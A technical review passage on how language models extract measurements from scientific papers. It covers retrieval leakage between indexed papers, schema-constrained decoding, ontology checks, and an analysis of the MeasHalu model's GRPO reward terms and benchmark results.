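Suppose the index contains the films paper and another group's earlier paper, which reports that "films annealed at 450 °C had a band gap of 3.0 eV". A search for the band gap of annealed films will match both passages. If the model uses the wrong one, the database will attribute 3.0 eV to the films paper. This hallucination is awkward to classify because the value was in the text the model received but not in the paper the record cites. Searching the cited paper for 3.0 eV would reveal the mistake, but comparing the record with the retrieved passages would not.

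Earlier papers can also cause omissions. A retrieval program usually gives the model only a limited number of passages, so text from other papers may replace the passage that contains the answer.

The results for Qwen-Max, which had the highest F1 in both domains with a cleared index, suggest that lost values were a large part of the problem. These counts follow from its precision and recall, for every 100 values in the gold annotation:

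| | Correct values returned | Wrong values returned |
|---|---|---|
| Nanozymes, index cleared | 24 | 8 |
| Nanozymes, earlier papers kept | 7 | 9 |
| Solar cells, index cleared | 47 | 33 |
| Solar cells, earlier papers kept | 2 | 39 |

With earlier papers in the index, the number of wrong values rose only slightly, but most of the correct ones disappeared. For solar cells, nearly everything Qwen-Max still returned was wrong. This may be because solar cell papers all report the same few performance figures for similar materials, which would make their passages easy to confuse.

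He and colleagues point out that proving values leaked from one paper to another would require a log of which passages RagFlow retrieved for each record, so they do not treat the gap as proof. The order of the papers could also provide evidence. The index contains only the first paper when that paper is processed and all of the papers by the time the last is processed, so if earlier papers cause the errors, accuracy should fall as the index grows.

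Anyone who builds a database with retrieval should either clear the index between papers or restrict each search to the paper in question. Either precaution takes little effort. The search should still include the paper's supplementary files, since they often contain details that the main text leaves out.

### What the benchmark shows about retrieval itself

Even with the index cleared, on average nearly half of the values returned for nanozymes and about two thirds of those for solar cells were wrong. Qwen-Max did better, with a quarter of its nanozyme values and two fifths of its solar cell values wrong. Some of the nanozyme errors came from the forced yes-or-no answers about chemical elements.

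The effect of retrieval is harder to judge. The set-ups without it scored far lower, but whole-paper extraction can work much better than that. Gemini 3 Pro got about 95% of fields right on spall strength papers without a retrieval step, although that figure includes correct blanks. A model that isn't given the field names is also likely to use different ones, and the scorer may then reject a correct value. The low scores may therefore be due more to the prompts and the small models than to reading a whole paper.

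For Qwen-Max on solar cells, retrieval mainly helped by finding more values. Recall was 47% with retrieval and 16% without, when the prompt identified the paper and the material, while precision was similar, at 59% and 56%. On nanozymes, however, precision also rose, from 36% to 75%.

Naming the material raised DeepSeek-V4's F1 on solar cells from 4% to 30% but lowered Qwen-Max's F1 on nanozymes from 12% to 7%, compared with a prompt that named neither the material nor the fields. He and colleagues acknowledge that the four set-ups differ in several ways, so the comparisons cannot isolate the effect of any one component.

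The way a program splits a paper may matter as much as the choice of model. In a side test, He and colleagues compared RagFlow's mode for academic papers with its general mode, using five papers for each model and domain. The academic mode gave a higher F1 for all four models in both domains, and raised F1 for DeepSeek-R1-32B on nanozymes from 1.6% to 29.6%. Five papers are too few to show how large the effect usually is.

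The benchmark also does not test whether a model can find the relevant materials or avoid inventing them, because the model is given the materials to look for. He and colleagues ran each test only once. DeepSeek-R1 drafted the gold annotation, which experts then corrected against the papers. This may have favoured the DeepSeek models, though they did not rank first.

### Extracted relations as input to another task

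Huang and colleagues tested whether a list of quantities and relations helps models turn descriptions of chemistry experiments into sequences of laboratory actions, such as adding 100 mg of a substance. They gave three models each of 100 descriptions, either alone or with a table of relations that Gemini or MeasHalu had extracted from it.

They scored the answers by comparing them with reference sequences. BLEU-2 measures how many of the output's words and word pairs also occur in the reference, and ROUGE-2 measures the overlap in word pairs:

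| Model | BLEU-2: no table | Gemini's table | MeasHalu's table | ROUGE-2: no table | Gemini's table | MeasHalu's table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.8 | 58.3 | 58.7 | 46.3 | 54.2 | 54.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 38.3 | 58.3 | 59.0 | 42.3 | 52.3 | 52.8 |
| GPT-5 | 50.4 | 50.6 | 51.6 | 52.5 | 51.3 | 51.6 |

The tables helped DeepSeek-R1 a great deal and Gemini 2.5 Pro moderately. GPT-5 gained at most about one BLEU-2 point, and its ROUGE-2 was highest without a table. Relations extracted by Gemini were almost as useful as those from MeasHalu, with scores differing by less than one point in every comparison. Most of the benefit evidently came from having the relations written out rather than from MeasHalu's more accurate extraction.

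Huang and colleagues put more weight on structural validity, which is meant to show whether a laboratory system could execute the actions. They write that it reached 82.3% with MeasHalu's relations, but this does not seem to fit their table, where validity with Gemini's relations is 10% to 13%. A difference of about 70 points would be very surprising, since the two sources gave nearly equal scores on every other measure. The text also gives BLEU scores of 19.8 and 16.3, far below the BLEU-2 scores in the table. The claim about validity is best set aside until someone explains these discrepancies.

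The test does not measure hallucination. Changing 100 mg to 10 mg would ruin the experiment but barely affect BLEU-2, because it alters only one word in a long sequence. Correct details can also lower the score. Huang and colleagues note that the reference sequences omit words such as "anhydrous" (free of water), which their extraction keeps.

### What a schema can guarantee

A schema affects the output more directly than a hint does, because software can block tokens that would violate the schema. Schilling-Wilhelmi and colleagues give the example of a number field, where the first token must be a digit and the model may then also write one decimal point. In a true-or-false field, only two of the 128,256 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary are allowed.

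A numeric field guarantees that the extracted band gap will be a number, but not that it will be correct. A badly chosen field can also introduce an error. If a paper gives a cooling rate as "<0.1" and the field accepts only numbers, the model has to drop the "<", which turns an upper limit into an exact value.

*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) measured form and content separately for five small models on 14 tasks, three of which involved extraction. Depending on the model, between 79% and 100% of answers followed the schema without enforcement, and all of them did with it. Content often improved too. Two models had written the prices on a receipt as text, such as "$4.98", and both got every value right once the software forced them to write numbers.

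Enforcing the schema did not make the models understand the task. When asked to search the web and then send an email, the smallest model produced only the search, which the schema allowed. A slightly larger model produced both steps and got full marks, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." The equivalent in a database of measurements would be a record whose fields are all filled but contain nothing useful.

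Larger models also produce correctly formatted answers that contain wrong values. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on questions about Wikipedia passages, scanned documents and meeting transcripts, all supplied as text. GPT-5.4's answers followed the schema 99.3% of the time, but only 80% of its values were correct, and fewer than half of its answers were correct in full. In one example, the passage supported "country music artist" but the answer was "American country music artist", which is valid JSON with an unsupported word. The scoring also rejects "United States" where the reference has "American", so the share of harmful errors is probably smaller than the share marked wrong.

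Models can fail to produce even valid output when a schema is large. In *ExtractBench*, none of six leading models from late 2025 produced valid output for financial reports with 369 fields. The number of fields and the length of the output mattered more than the length of the document. Loan agreements of 100 to 250 pages, with only 13 fields, had the highest pass rate. In another domain, 90% of the outputs were valid but the pass rate was only 12.5%. For a database with many fields, requesting a few at a time, as in the nanozyme set-up, would probably be safer.

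Some evidence suggests that a detailed schema improves the content of an output as well as its form. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) used about 100 general instructions, each with a schema and a correct answer, and counted an output as right only if it matched the answer exactly. Every model did best when the software enforced the specific schema, less well when it enforced only JSON syntax, and worst when it enforced neither. However, exact matching rewards correct field names, so some of this gain must be in form rather than content. Singh and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which format constraints made answers or reasoning worse.

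### Ontologies and consistency checks

An ontology, a formal list of the concepts in a field and the relations they can have, adds some knowledge of the subject to the schema. For example, it can record that a band gap belongs to a material and is an energy. Schilling-Wilhelmi and colleagues describe SPIRES, a tool that links each extracted name to a standard identifier in an existing ontology. If a name has no match, a person can check whether the model made it up. New materials, which are often the reason for reading a paper, also have no match.

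Most systems apply such rules after the model has finished. *Ontology-to-tools compilation for executable semantic constraint enforcement in LLM agents* (2026) instead builds them into tools that the model calls while extracting data from scientific text. For the films, a tool for creating records could reject a band gap in kelvin and return an error message, so the model could look again. But a rule that required a measurement temperature for every band gap would encourage the model to invent one, just as a required field does.

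Checks that connect several fields are more promising for catching misattributions. Schilling-Wilhelmi and colleagues describe a project that extracted nuclear magnetic resonance spectra, which depend on the arrangement of atoms in a molecule, and tested whether each spectrum was consistent with the molecule's formula. A spectrum attached to the wrong molecule would often fail that test, even if both the spectrum and the formula were in the paper. Similarly, a chemical reaction should have the same number of each kind of atom on both sides. The band gaps of the two films have no fixed relation to the annealing, so a similar check would not find the swap.

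The software could also combine a schema with candidate values by restricting the value field to quantities that another program had found in the paper. Like a tagger, the model would then be unable to invent 300 K, but it would also be unable to return a quantity the program had missed. Allowing every number in the paper would avoid most of those omissions, but the model could then return figure and page numbers as values.

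## Training a model to avoid measurement hallucinations

Follow-up questions, hints and schemas leave the language model unchanged. Training changes its weights, the numbers that determine how likely each next token is, so the model should become less likely to write "300 K" for the films. For MeasHalu, Huang and colleagues trained three small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters (0.5B, 3B and 7B). The models learned first from worked examples and then by trial and error.

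### Learning from examples and from rewards

Learning from worked examples is called supervised fine-tuning. Each example pairs a prompt with the answer the model should give, and training raises the probability of every token in that answer. For an answer with tokens y₁ to yₙ, the program minimises

loss = −[log p(y₁) + log p(y₂) + … + log p(yₙ)]

where each probability depends on the prompt and the tokens so far. This loss treats all tokens alike. In an answer with several hundred tokens of reasoning, "3.3" instead of "3.2" is a single wrong token, and the loss has no way of knowing that it ruins the record. Adjali, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *EAGER*, a study of training for a related extraction task, make the same criticism: fine-tuning optimises the likelihood of the text, not the quality of the extraction.

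Changing every weight also takes a lot of memory. Many researchers therefore use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes most of the model and trains only a small set of parameters. *LLMs-Powered Accurate Extraction, Querying and Intelligent Management* (2025) uses LoRA on data about two-dimensional materials, partly because updating every weight on a small collection of papers can damage abilities the model already has.

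Reinforcement learning scores whole answers instead of tokens. MeasHalu uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method from 2024 that works as follows:

1. Sample several answers to the same prompt.
2. Score each answer with a reward function.
3. Calculate each answer's advantage, which is (its reward − the group's mean reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation.
4. Adjust the weights to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

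Suppose a model answers a question about the films four times, and one answer is right (reward 1) and three are wrong (reward 0). The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. One reason to fine-tune the model first is to make it more likely that some of its answers are right.

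An older method, PPO, needs a second model to predict the expected reward. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) explains that GRPO uses the group's mean reward instead. Standard GRPO also limits how much each update can change the model. *KARL* (2026), which applies GRPO to hallucination in general, describes a further penalty for differing too much from a reference model.

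### MeasHalu's training examples

Huang and colleagues made two sets of examples for quantities. For the larger one, they ran Quantulum3, a program that recognises quantities, on unannotated abstracts of scientific papers. A language model then checked the program's suggestions against the text, dropped the false ones and wrote out its reasoning. This gave 20,000 reasoning traces, each ending in a list of quantities.

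The other set came from MeasEval's training paragraphs. The language model received the gold quantities and had to write reasoning that led to them. A program kept only the reasoning whose final answer matched the gold annotation.

Both methods can teach mistakes. A quantity that Quantulum3 missed may also be missing from the trace, since the language model's job was mainly to check suggestions. In the second set, the model knew the answer in advance, so it could justify the right answer with a wrong argument, and the filter looked only at the answer. (The paper's appendix also seems to have swapped the labels on the two prompts. The one labelled for gold-based traces supplies Quantulum3's suggestions, and the other supplies the gold answers.)

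For relations, the training traces follow the sentence-based procedure. Rules generated these traces directly from MeasEval's annotations.

### Rewards for quantities

The reward for a list of quantities is the sum of four terms. In the formulas, λ and β stand for constants that set the strength of each part:

| Term | Formula |
|---|---|
| Format | 1 if the answer has the required sections in order, otherwise 0 |
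| Scope | −λ × (number of strings like "Fig. 1") + β × (precision of the answers) |
| Fabrication | −λ × (number of strings that the parsers cannot read as a quantity) |
| Misclassification | F1 − λ × (1 − precision), both calculated on tokens |

Huang and colleagues do not give the values of these constants, so it is impossible to calculate the total reward for an answer.

As printed, the formula for the fabrication term penalises strings that the parsers cannot read, such as "high temperature", so it does not penalise an invented "300 K". The accompanying text says that the penalty "includes grounding constraints", which would presumably check the string against the source, but the formula contains no such check. The published code may include one.

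The invented value would still lower the reward through the two terms that compare the answer with the gold annotation. If the model returned 450 °C, 3.2 eV, 3.4 eV and 300 K, three of its four answers would be right, so the precision in the scope term would be 0.75 instead of the 1 it would be without the 300 K. The term penalizes any answer that doesn't match in the same way, whether the model invented it, misread it or copied too many words. It also doesn't penalize omissions, since a model that returned only "3.2 eV" would also have a precision of 1.

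The misclassification term is meant to discourage overlong spans. The table shows its value for several answers when the gold quantity is "3.2 eV", splitting at spaces and setting λ to 1, which is what the corresponding term for relations uses:

| Returned | Precision | F1 | F1 − (1 − precision) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 eV | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3.2 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 3.3 eV | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
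| band gap of 3.2 eV | 0.40 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| 300 K | 0.00 | 0.00 | −1.00 |

An invented value of 3.3 eV scores slightly better than the true value with three extra words, "band gap of 3.2 eV". The order reverses only if λ is below about 0.71. Splitting the text into smaller tokens, as language models do, could favor the invented value even more, because "3.2" and "3.3" differ by a single digit. For a database, the true value should score better even with the extra words, because a program can easily remove them but cannot correct a wrong number.

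The term also penalises answers that are too short less than answers that are too long. If the gold quantity is "approximately 400 °C", a model that returns "400 °C" still gets 0.80. This is a mild penalty for making an approximate figure exact, although the modifier field may still record that the value is approximate.

### Rewards for relations

The reward for relations has three terms. The misclassification term is F1 − (1 − precision), as in the table above. The format term is 1 if the answer contains its analysis sections and follows the format the model learned in fine-tuning, and 0 otherwise. According to the text, every sentence the model extracts must also be traceable to the source, but this check, too, is missing from the formula.

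The third term rewards completeness. The program matches each returned record with a gold record and calculates

λ × (number of parts they share) + β × (1 if the returned record has every gold part, otherwise 0)

It then adds a weighted sum of the F1 scores for the different components, with more weight on those that are harder to find.

The bonus for a fully correct record is the only part of the training that directly addresses the swapped band gaps. The gold record for 3.4 eV has four parts: the value, its unit, "band gap" and "untreated films". A model that assigns 3.4 eV to the annealed films gets three parts right, so it earns 3λ and no bonus. With the right films, it would earn 4λ + β. Without the bonus, naming the right films would add only λ, a weak incentive to match the value to its sample.

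However, the bonus requires only that no gold part is missing. If the model returned the correct record for 3.4 eV but added an invented qualifier, "at 300 K", it would keep the whole bonus. Only the precision-based parts of the reward would penalize the addition. Whether the model learns to leave a field empty therefore depends on how heavily those parts count relative to the bonus, and the weights are unknown.

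### Results on MeasEval and newer papers

The trained 7B model scored 0.512 overall on MeasEval, against 0.479 without GRPO. On MeasEval-Ext, the set of newer passages with unfamiliar units, it scored 0.578. LIORI, the tagger that won the 2021 competition, is included for comparison:

| Component | LIORI | 7B without GRPO | 7B with GRPO | 7B with GRPO, MeasEval-Ext |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 0.861 | 0.846 | 0.848 | 0.861 |
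| Unit | 0.722 | 0.863 | 0.860 | 0.832 |
| Modifier | 0.642 | 0.610 | 0.607 | 0.539 |
| Measured entity | 0.437 | 0.429 | 0.455 | 0.555 |
| HasQuantity | 0.482 | 0.433 | 0.472 | 0.551 |
| Measured property | 0.467 | 0.397 | 0.442 | 0.522 |
| HasProperty | 0.318 | 0.272 | 0.310 | 0.459 |
| Qualifier | 0.163 | 0.155 | 0.170 | 0.159 |
| Qualifies | 0.092 | 0.063 | 0.100 | 0.097 |
| Overall | 0.519 | 0.479 | 0.512 | 0.578 |

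GRPO improved the links between parts but hardly changed quantities, units or modifiers. "Without GRPO" probably means without the GRPO stage for relations, because the quantity score of 0.846 is far above the 0.585 that the 7B quantity model reached before its own GRPO stage. The list of quantities must therefore have come from a better source. If only the relations stage was left out, the gain of 0.033 understates the total contribution of reinforcement learning.

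The training taught a small model to do this task better than much larger models that had only a prompt. The 3B version of MeasHalu scored 0.460 on MeasEval, while the best scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were 0.440 and 0.406. The 0.5B version scored lower than both, at 0.347. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 date from 2025, and newer models would probably narrow the gap. GRPO needed only one graphics card, an Nvidia A800.

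The 7B language model scores roughly the same as LIORI, a tagger from five years earlier, and slightly lower on quantities, the component where fabrication would show up. LIORI had the advantage of combining six models, and its score also benefited from duplicate and overlapping quantities, falling to 0.487 when these are removed. Even so, a tagger cannot write a number that is missing from the paper, so the training mostly brings a generative model back to the level taggers had already reached. The generative model's main clear advantage is in units, where it scores 0.860 against LIORI's 0.722.

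The higher score on MeasEval-Ext is surprising because Huang and colleagues chose its passages to be difficult. Gemini 2.5 Pro also scored slightly higher on it than on MeasEval, so some passages may be easier apart from their notation. Annotators also agreed more on entities than in MeasEval, but they agreed less on properties, and the model scored higher on both. The model did worse on modifiers, where unfamiliar expressions may cause the most trouble. There is no result on this set for the model without GRPO or for any of the 2021 taggers, so the advantage over prompted models could come entirely from fine-tuning.

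### Which parts of the training mattered

Huang and colleagues trained further versions of the quantity model with some steps or rewards left out. These are the quantity scores on MeasEval:

| Training | 0.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only traces from Quantulum3's suggestions | 0.475 | 0.481 | 0.465 |
| Only traces from gold annotations | 0.408 | 0.346 | 0.397 |
| Both sets of traces | 0.596 | 0.539 | 0.585 |
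| Both, then GRPO without the scope term | 0.702 | 0.735 | 0.739 |
| Both, then GRPO without the fabrication term | 0.582 | 0.779 | 0.792 |
| Both, then full GRPO | 0.749 | 0.812 | 0.849 |

Fine-tuning alone did surprisingly little. The untrained 7B model scored 0.491 with rule-based prompting, higher than after training on either set of traces alone, although the prompts differ. Huang and colleagues conclude that the gold annotations were not enough for the models to learn MeasEval's rules. But LIORI learned from the same annotated paragraphs and scored 0.861, so the annotations evidently contain enough information. Long reasoning traces may be an inefficient way to teach a model where a quantity begins and ends. GRPO compares the final answers with the gold annotation, which would explain why it helped so much.

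The fabrication term mattered most for the smallest model, since without it GRPO left the 0.5B model no better than before. The larger models lost more when the scope term was missing. This pattern fits the formulas, because a small model is more likely to return strings that are not quantities, while a larger one mostly returns plausible quantities that only a comparison with the gold annotation can reject. The experiment does not prove this explanation, because it removed both parts of the scope term at once, the check for labels such as "Fig. 1" and the precision of the answers.

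For relations, the overall scores were:

| Training | 0.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No GRPO | 0.312 | 0.433 | 0.479 |
| GRPO without the misclassification term | 0.329 | 0.451 | 0.481 |
| GRPO without the completeness term | 0.338 | 0.451 | 0.485 |
| Full GRPO | 0.347 | 0.460 | 0.512 |

In the 7B model, removing either term eliminated most of the benefit of GRPO. The model may need both to improve because one rewards finding more parts while the other penalises extra words. Without the misclassification term, the 7B model scored 0.041 on linking qualifiers, lower than its score without any GRPO (0.063). The smaller models kept about half or more of their gains when one term was missing.

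Some component scores vary too much between runs to interpret. For example, the 0.5B model without the completeness term has a qualifier score of 0.309, higher than any other system's, but the standard deviation between runs is 0.377, so one run must have been very different from the others.

### Fewer wrong items, or fewer items?

The claim that MeasHalu reduces hallucination rates rests on these F1 scores and on precision and recall in two further tests, not on counts of each type of error. Readers could easily misread the F1 gains in particular, because the reward and the test measure almost the same thing. Training rewarded the model for matching MeasEval's annotators word for word, and the test measures how well it matches them.

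Precision and recall on sparse components such as qualifiers are more informative. The last two columns follow from the reported figures, with partial overlap accepted as a match:

| Model | Precision | Recall | Correct per 100 in gold | Wrong per 100 in gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeasHalu-7B | 0.436 | 0.246 | 25 | 32 |
| MeasHalu-7B without GRPO | 0.325 | 0.259 | 26 | 54 |
| GPT-5 | 0.220 | 0.348 | 35 | 123 |
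| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.225 | 0.360 | 36 | 124 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.269 | 0.202 | 20 | 55 |

MeasHalu returned about a quarter as many wrong items as GPT-5, but it also found fewer of the right ones. It missed three quarters of the measurement conditions, which is a serious weakness for a database that needs them, even if the conditions it does return are more often right.

Most of the omissions predate GRPO, since recall was already only 0.259 before it. GRPO then removed about 40% of the wrong items and roughly 5% of the correct ones, which is a good tradeoff. Because this test is lenient about span boundaries, the result is probably the best evidence that the rewards did more than adjust those boundaries. It doesn't show how many of the removed items were hallucinations, though, because annotators agree so little on qualifiers.

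The test on chemical patents gave a similar result. Without further training, MeasHalu had a precision of 0.847 and an F1 of 0.757, while GPT-5, given the same MeasEval-style prompt, had a precision of 0.532 and an F1 of 0.586. For every 100 items in the gold annotation, GPT-5 returned 58 wrong items and MeasHalu returned 12. GPT-5 also found slightly fewer of the correct items.

However, that prompt uses the format MeasHalu was trained on. Prompts written for chemistry raised DeepSeek-R1's F1 from 0.524 to 0.751 and DeepSeek-V3's from 0.451 to 0.712. Huang and colleagues did not report a score for GPT-5 with such a prompt. If it had gained as much as DeepSeek-R1, it would have scored about 0.81 and beaten MeasHalu. The result shows that the training carries over to another kind of document, but not that MeasHalu beats a well-prompted large model on such documents. Huang and colleagues also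 did not test a version without GRPO, so the high precision might come from fine-tuning.

Huang and colleagues also cite the model's increased certainty as evidence. GRPO roughly halved the average entropy of the spans for quantities, units and modifiers, from 0.0071 to 0.0034 bits, and lowered it from 0.115 to 0.066 bits for entities, properties and qualifiers. The share of samples with at least one very uncertain token fell from 34% to 15% for entities, properties and qualifiers. For quantities, units and modifiers it doubled, but only from 0.77% to 1.54%, which is consistent with an increase from one sample to two out of 130.

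In the furnace example, GRPO raised the probability that the model gave to the right entity from about 44% to about 96%, counting every way of writing "Samples". The model became more certain of the correct answer. But GRPO makes some answers more likely at the expense of others, so entropy would tend to fall even if the reward favoured the wrong ones.

### Other trained extractors

Researchers were fine-tuning generative models for extraction well before MeasHalu. Dagdelen and colleagues published the best-known early example in 2024. According to Sundaram and colleagues, about 500 annotated examples were enough to train GPT-3 and Llama 2 on three kinds of materials records, with a best F1 of about 0.82 for dopants (small additions that change a material's properties). They also describe another early comparison, in which a fine-tuned GPT-3 extracted data better than GPT-4 at much lower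 cost. More recently, LLaMat's developers trained it on about 30 billion tokens of materials text and crystal data before fine-tuning it, and reported that it extracted data better than much larger commercial models.

Fine-tuning does not by itself make a model cautious. Verma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Extraction of Process-Structure-Properties Relationships in Materials Science*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 33 annotated abstracts about high-temperature materials and compared it with a tagger trained on the same number. The models had to find terms such as materials, properties and numbers. These scores accept partly overlapping spans, in percent:

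| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Most common error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o | 65.8 | 76.0 | 70.5 | Term that is not in the gold annotation |
| Tagger | 69.5 | 61.0 | 64.9 | Missed term |
| Tagger with more training data | 74.0 | 71.6 | 72.8 | Partly wrong span |

GPT-4o found more terms than the tagger but also returned more wrong ones, about 39 for every 100 terms in the gold annotation, compared with 27 for the tagger. With extra abstracts from a second field, the tagger had the highest F1 of the three, although its test set then also included that field. Verma and colleagues do not say how many of GPT-4o's extra terms were absent from the abstracts. Many probably did appear there, but the annotators had chosen not to mark them.

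Fine-tuning can also teach a model a shortcut. GPT-3.5-Turbo, for example, learned to pair materials and values by their order in a list. MeasEval's paragraphs may contain similar regularities, and a test set drawn from the same collection would not show whether a model relies on them. Results on MeasEval-Ext and the patents are therefore more valuable than another half-point gain on MeasEval.

Reinforcement learning sometimes adds less than it did to MeasHalu's quantity scores. *SO-Bench* (2025), which tests structured output from models that read images, used a reward based on the share of correct fields. For a 3B model, reinforcement learning alone did much worse than supervised fine-tuning, and adding it after fine-tuning helped only very slightly. *SO-Bench* attributes this to a small model learning less from its own attempts than from a stronger model's answers. In MeasHalu, the fine-tuned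 quantity models scored well below taggers before GRPO, so GRPO had more errors to correct.

Adjali and colleagues have already developed a better reward for discouraging fabrication. They trained models for event extraction, which finds the word that signals an event and the people or things involved. One reward term checks whether each returned string appears word for word in the source. Others penalise returning more items than the gold annotation contains, reward coverage of the gold items, and penalise oversized spans. The method rescales each term within the group before adding them up, so nobody has to choose weights by hand and no single term can dominate. It outperformed prompting, supervised fine-tuning and earlier reinforcement methods on seven datasets.

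In the film example, the word-for-word check would penalise both 300 K and 3.3 eV, while MeasHalu's fabrication term, as printed, would penalise neither. The check suits MeasEval because the annotators copied quantities exactly as printed. It also needs no gold annotation, so a model could be trained on any paper, including the 20,000 abstracts for which only Quantulum3's suggestions exist. It would have to be one reward term among several, because a model can pass it by returning nothing and it would accept the swapped band gaps. Rewarding correct attribution still requires people to read the passage and record which value belongs to which film.

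Sundaram and colleagues consider the need for expert-annotated examples a bigger obstacle to fine-tuning than computing power, and think that prompting a large commercial model is often simpler. Fine-tuning makes more sense for someone who has to process millions of paragraphs in a fixed format, because a small model with a short prompt is much cheaper to run.
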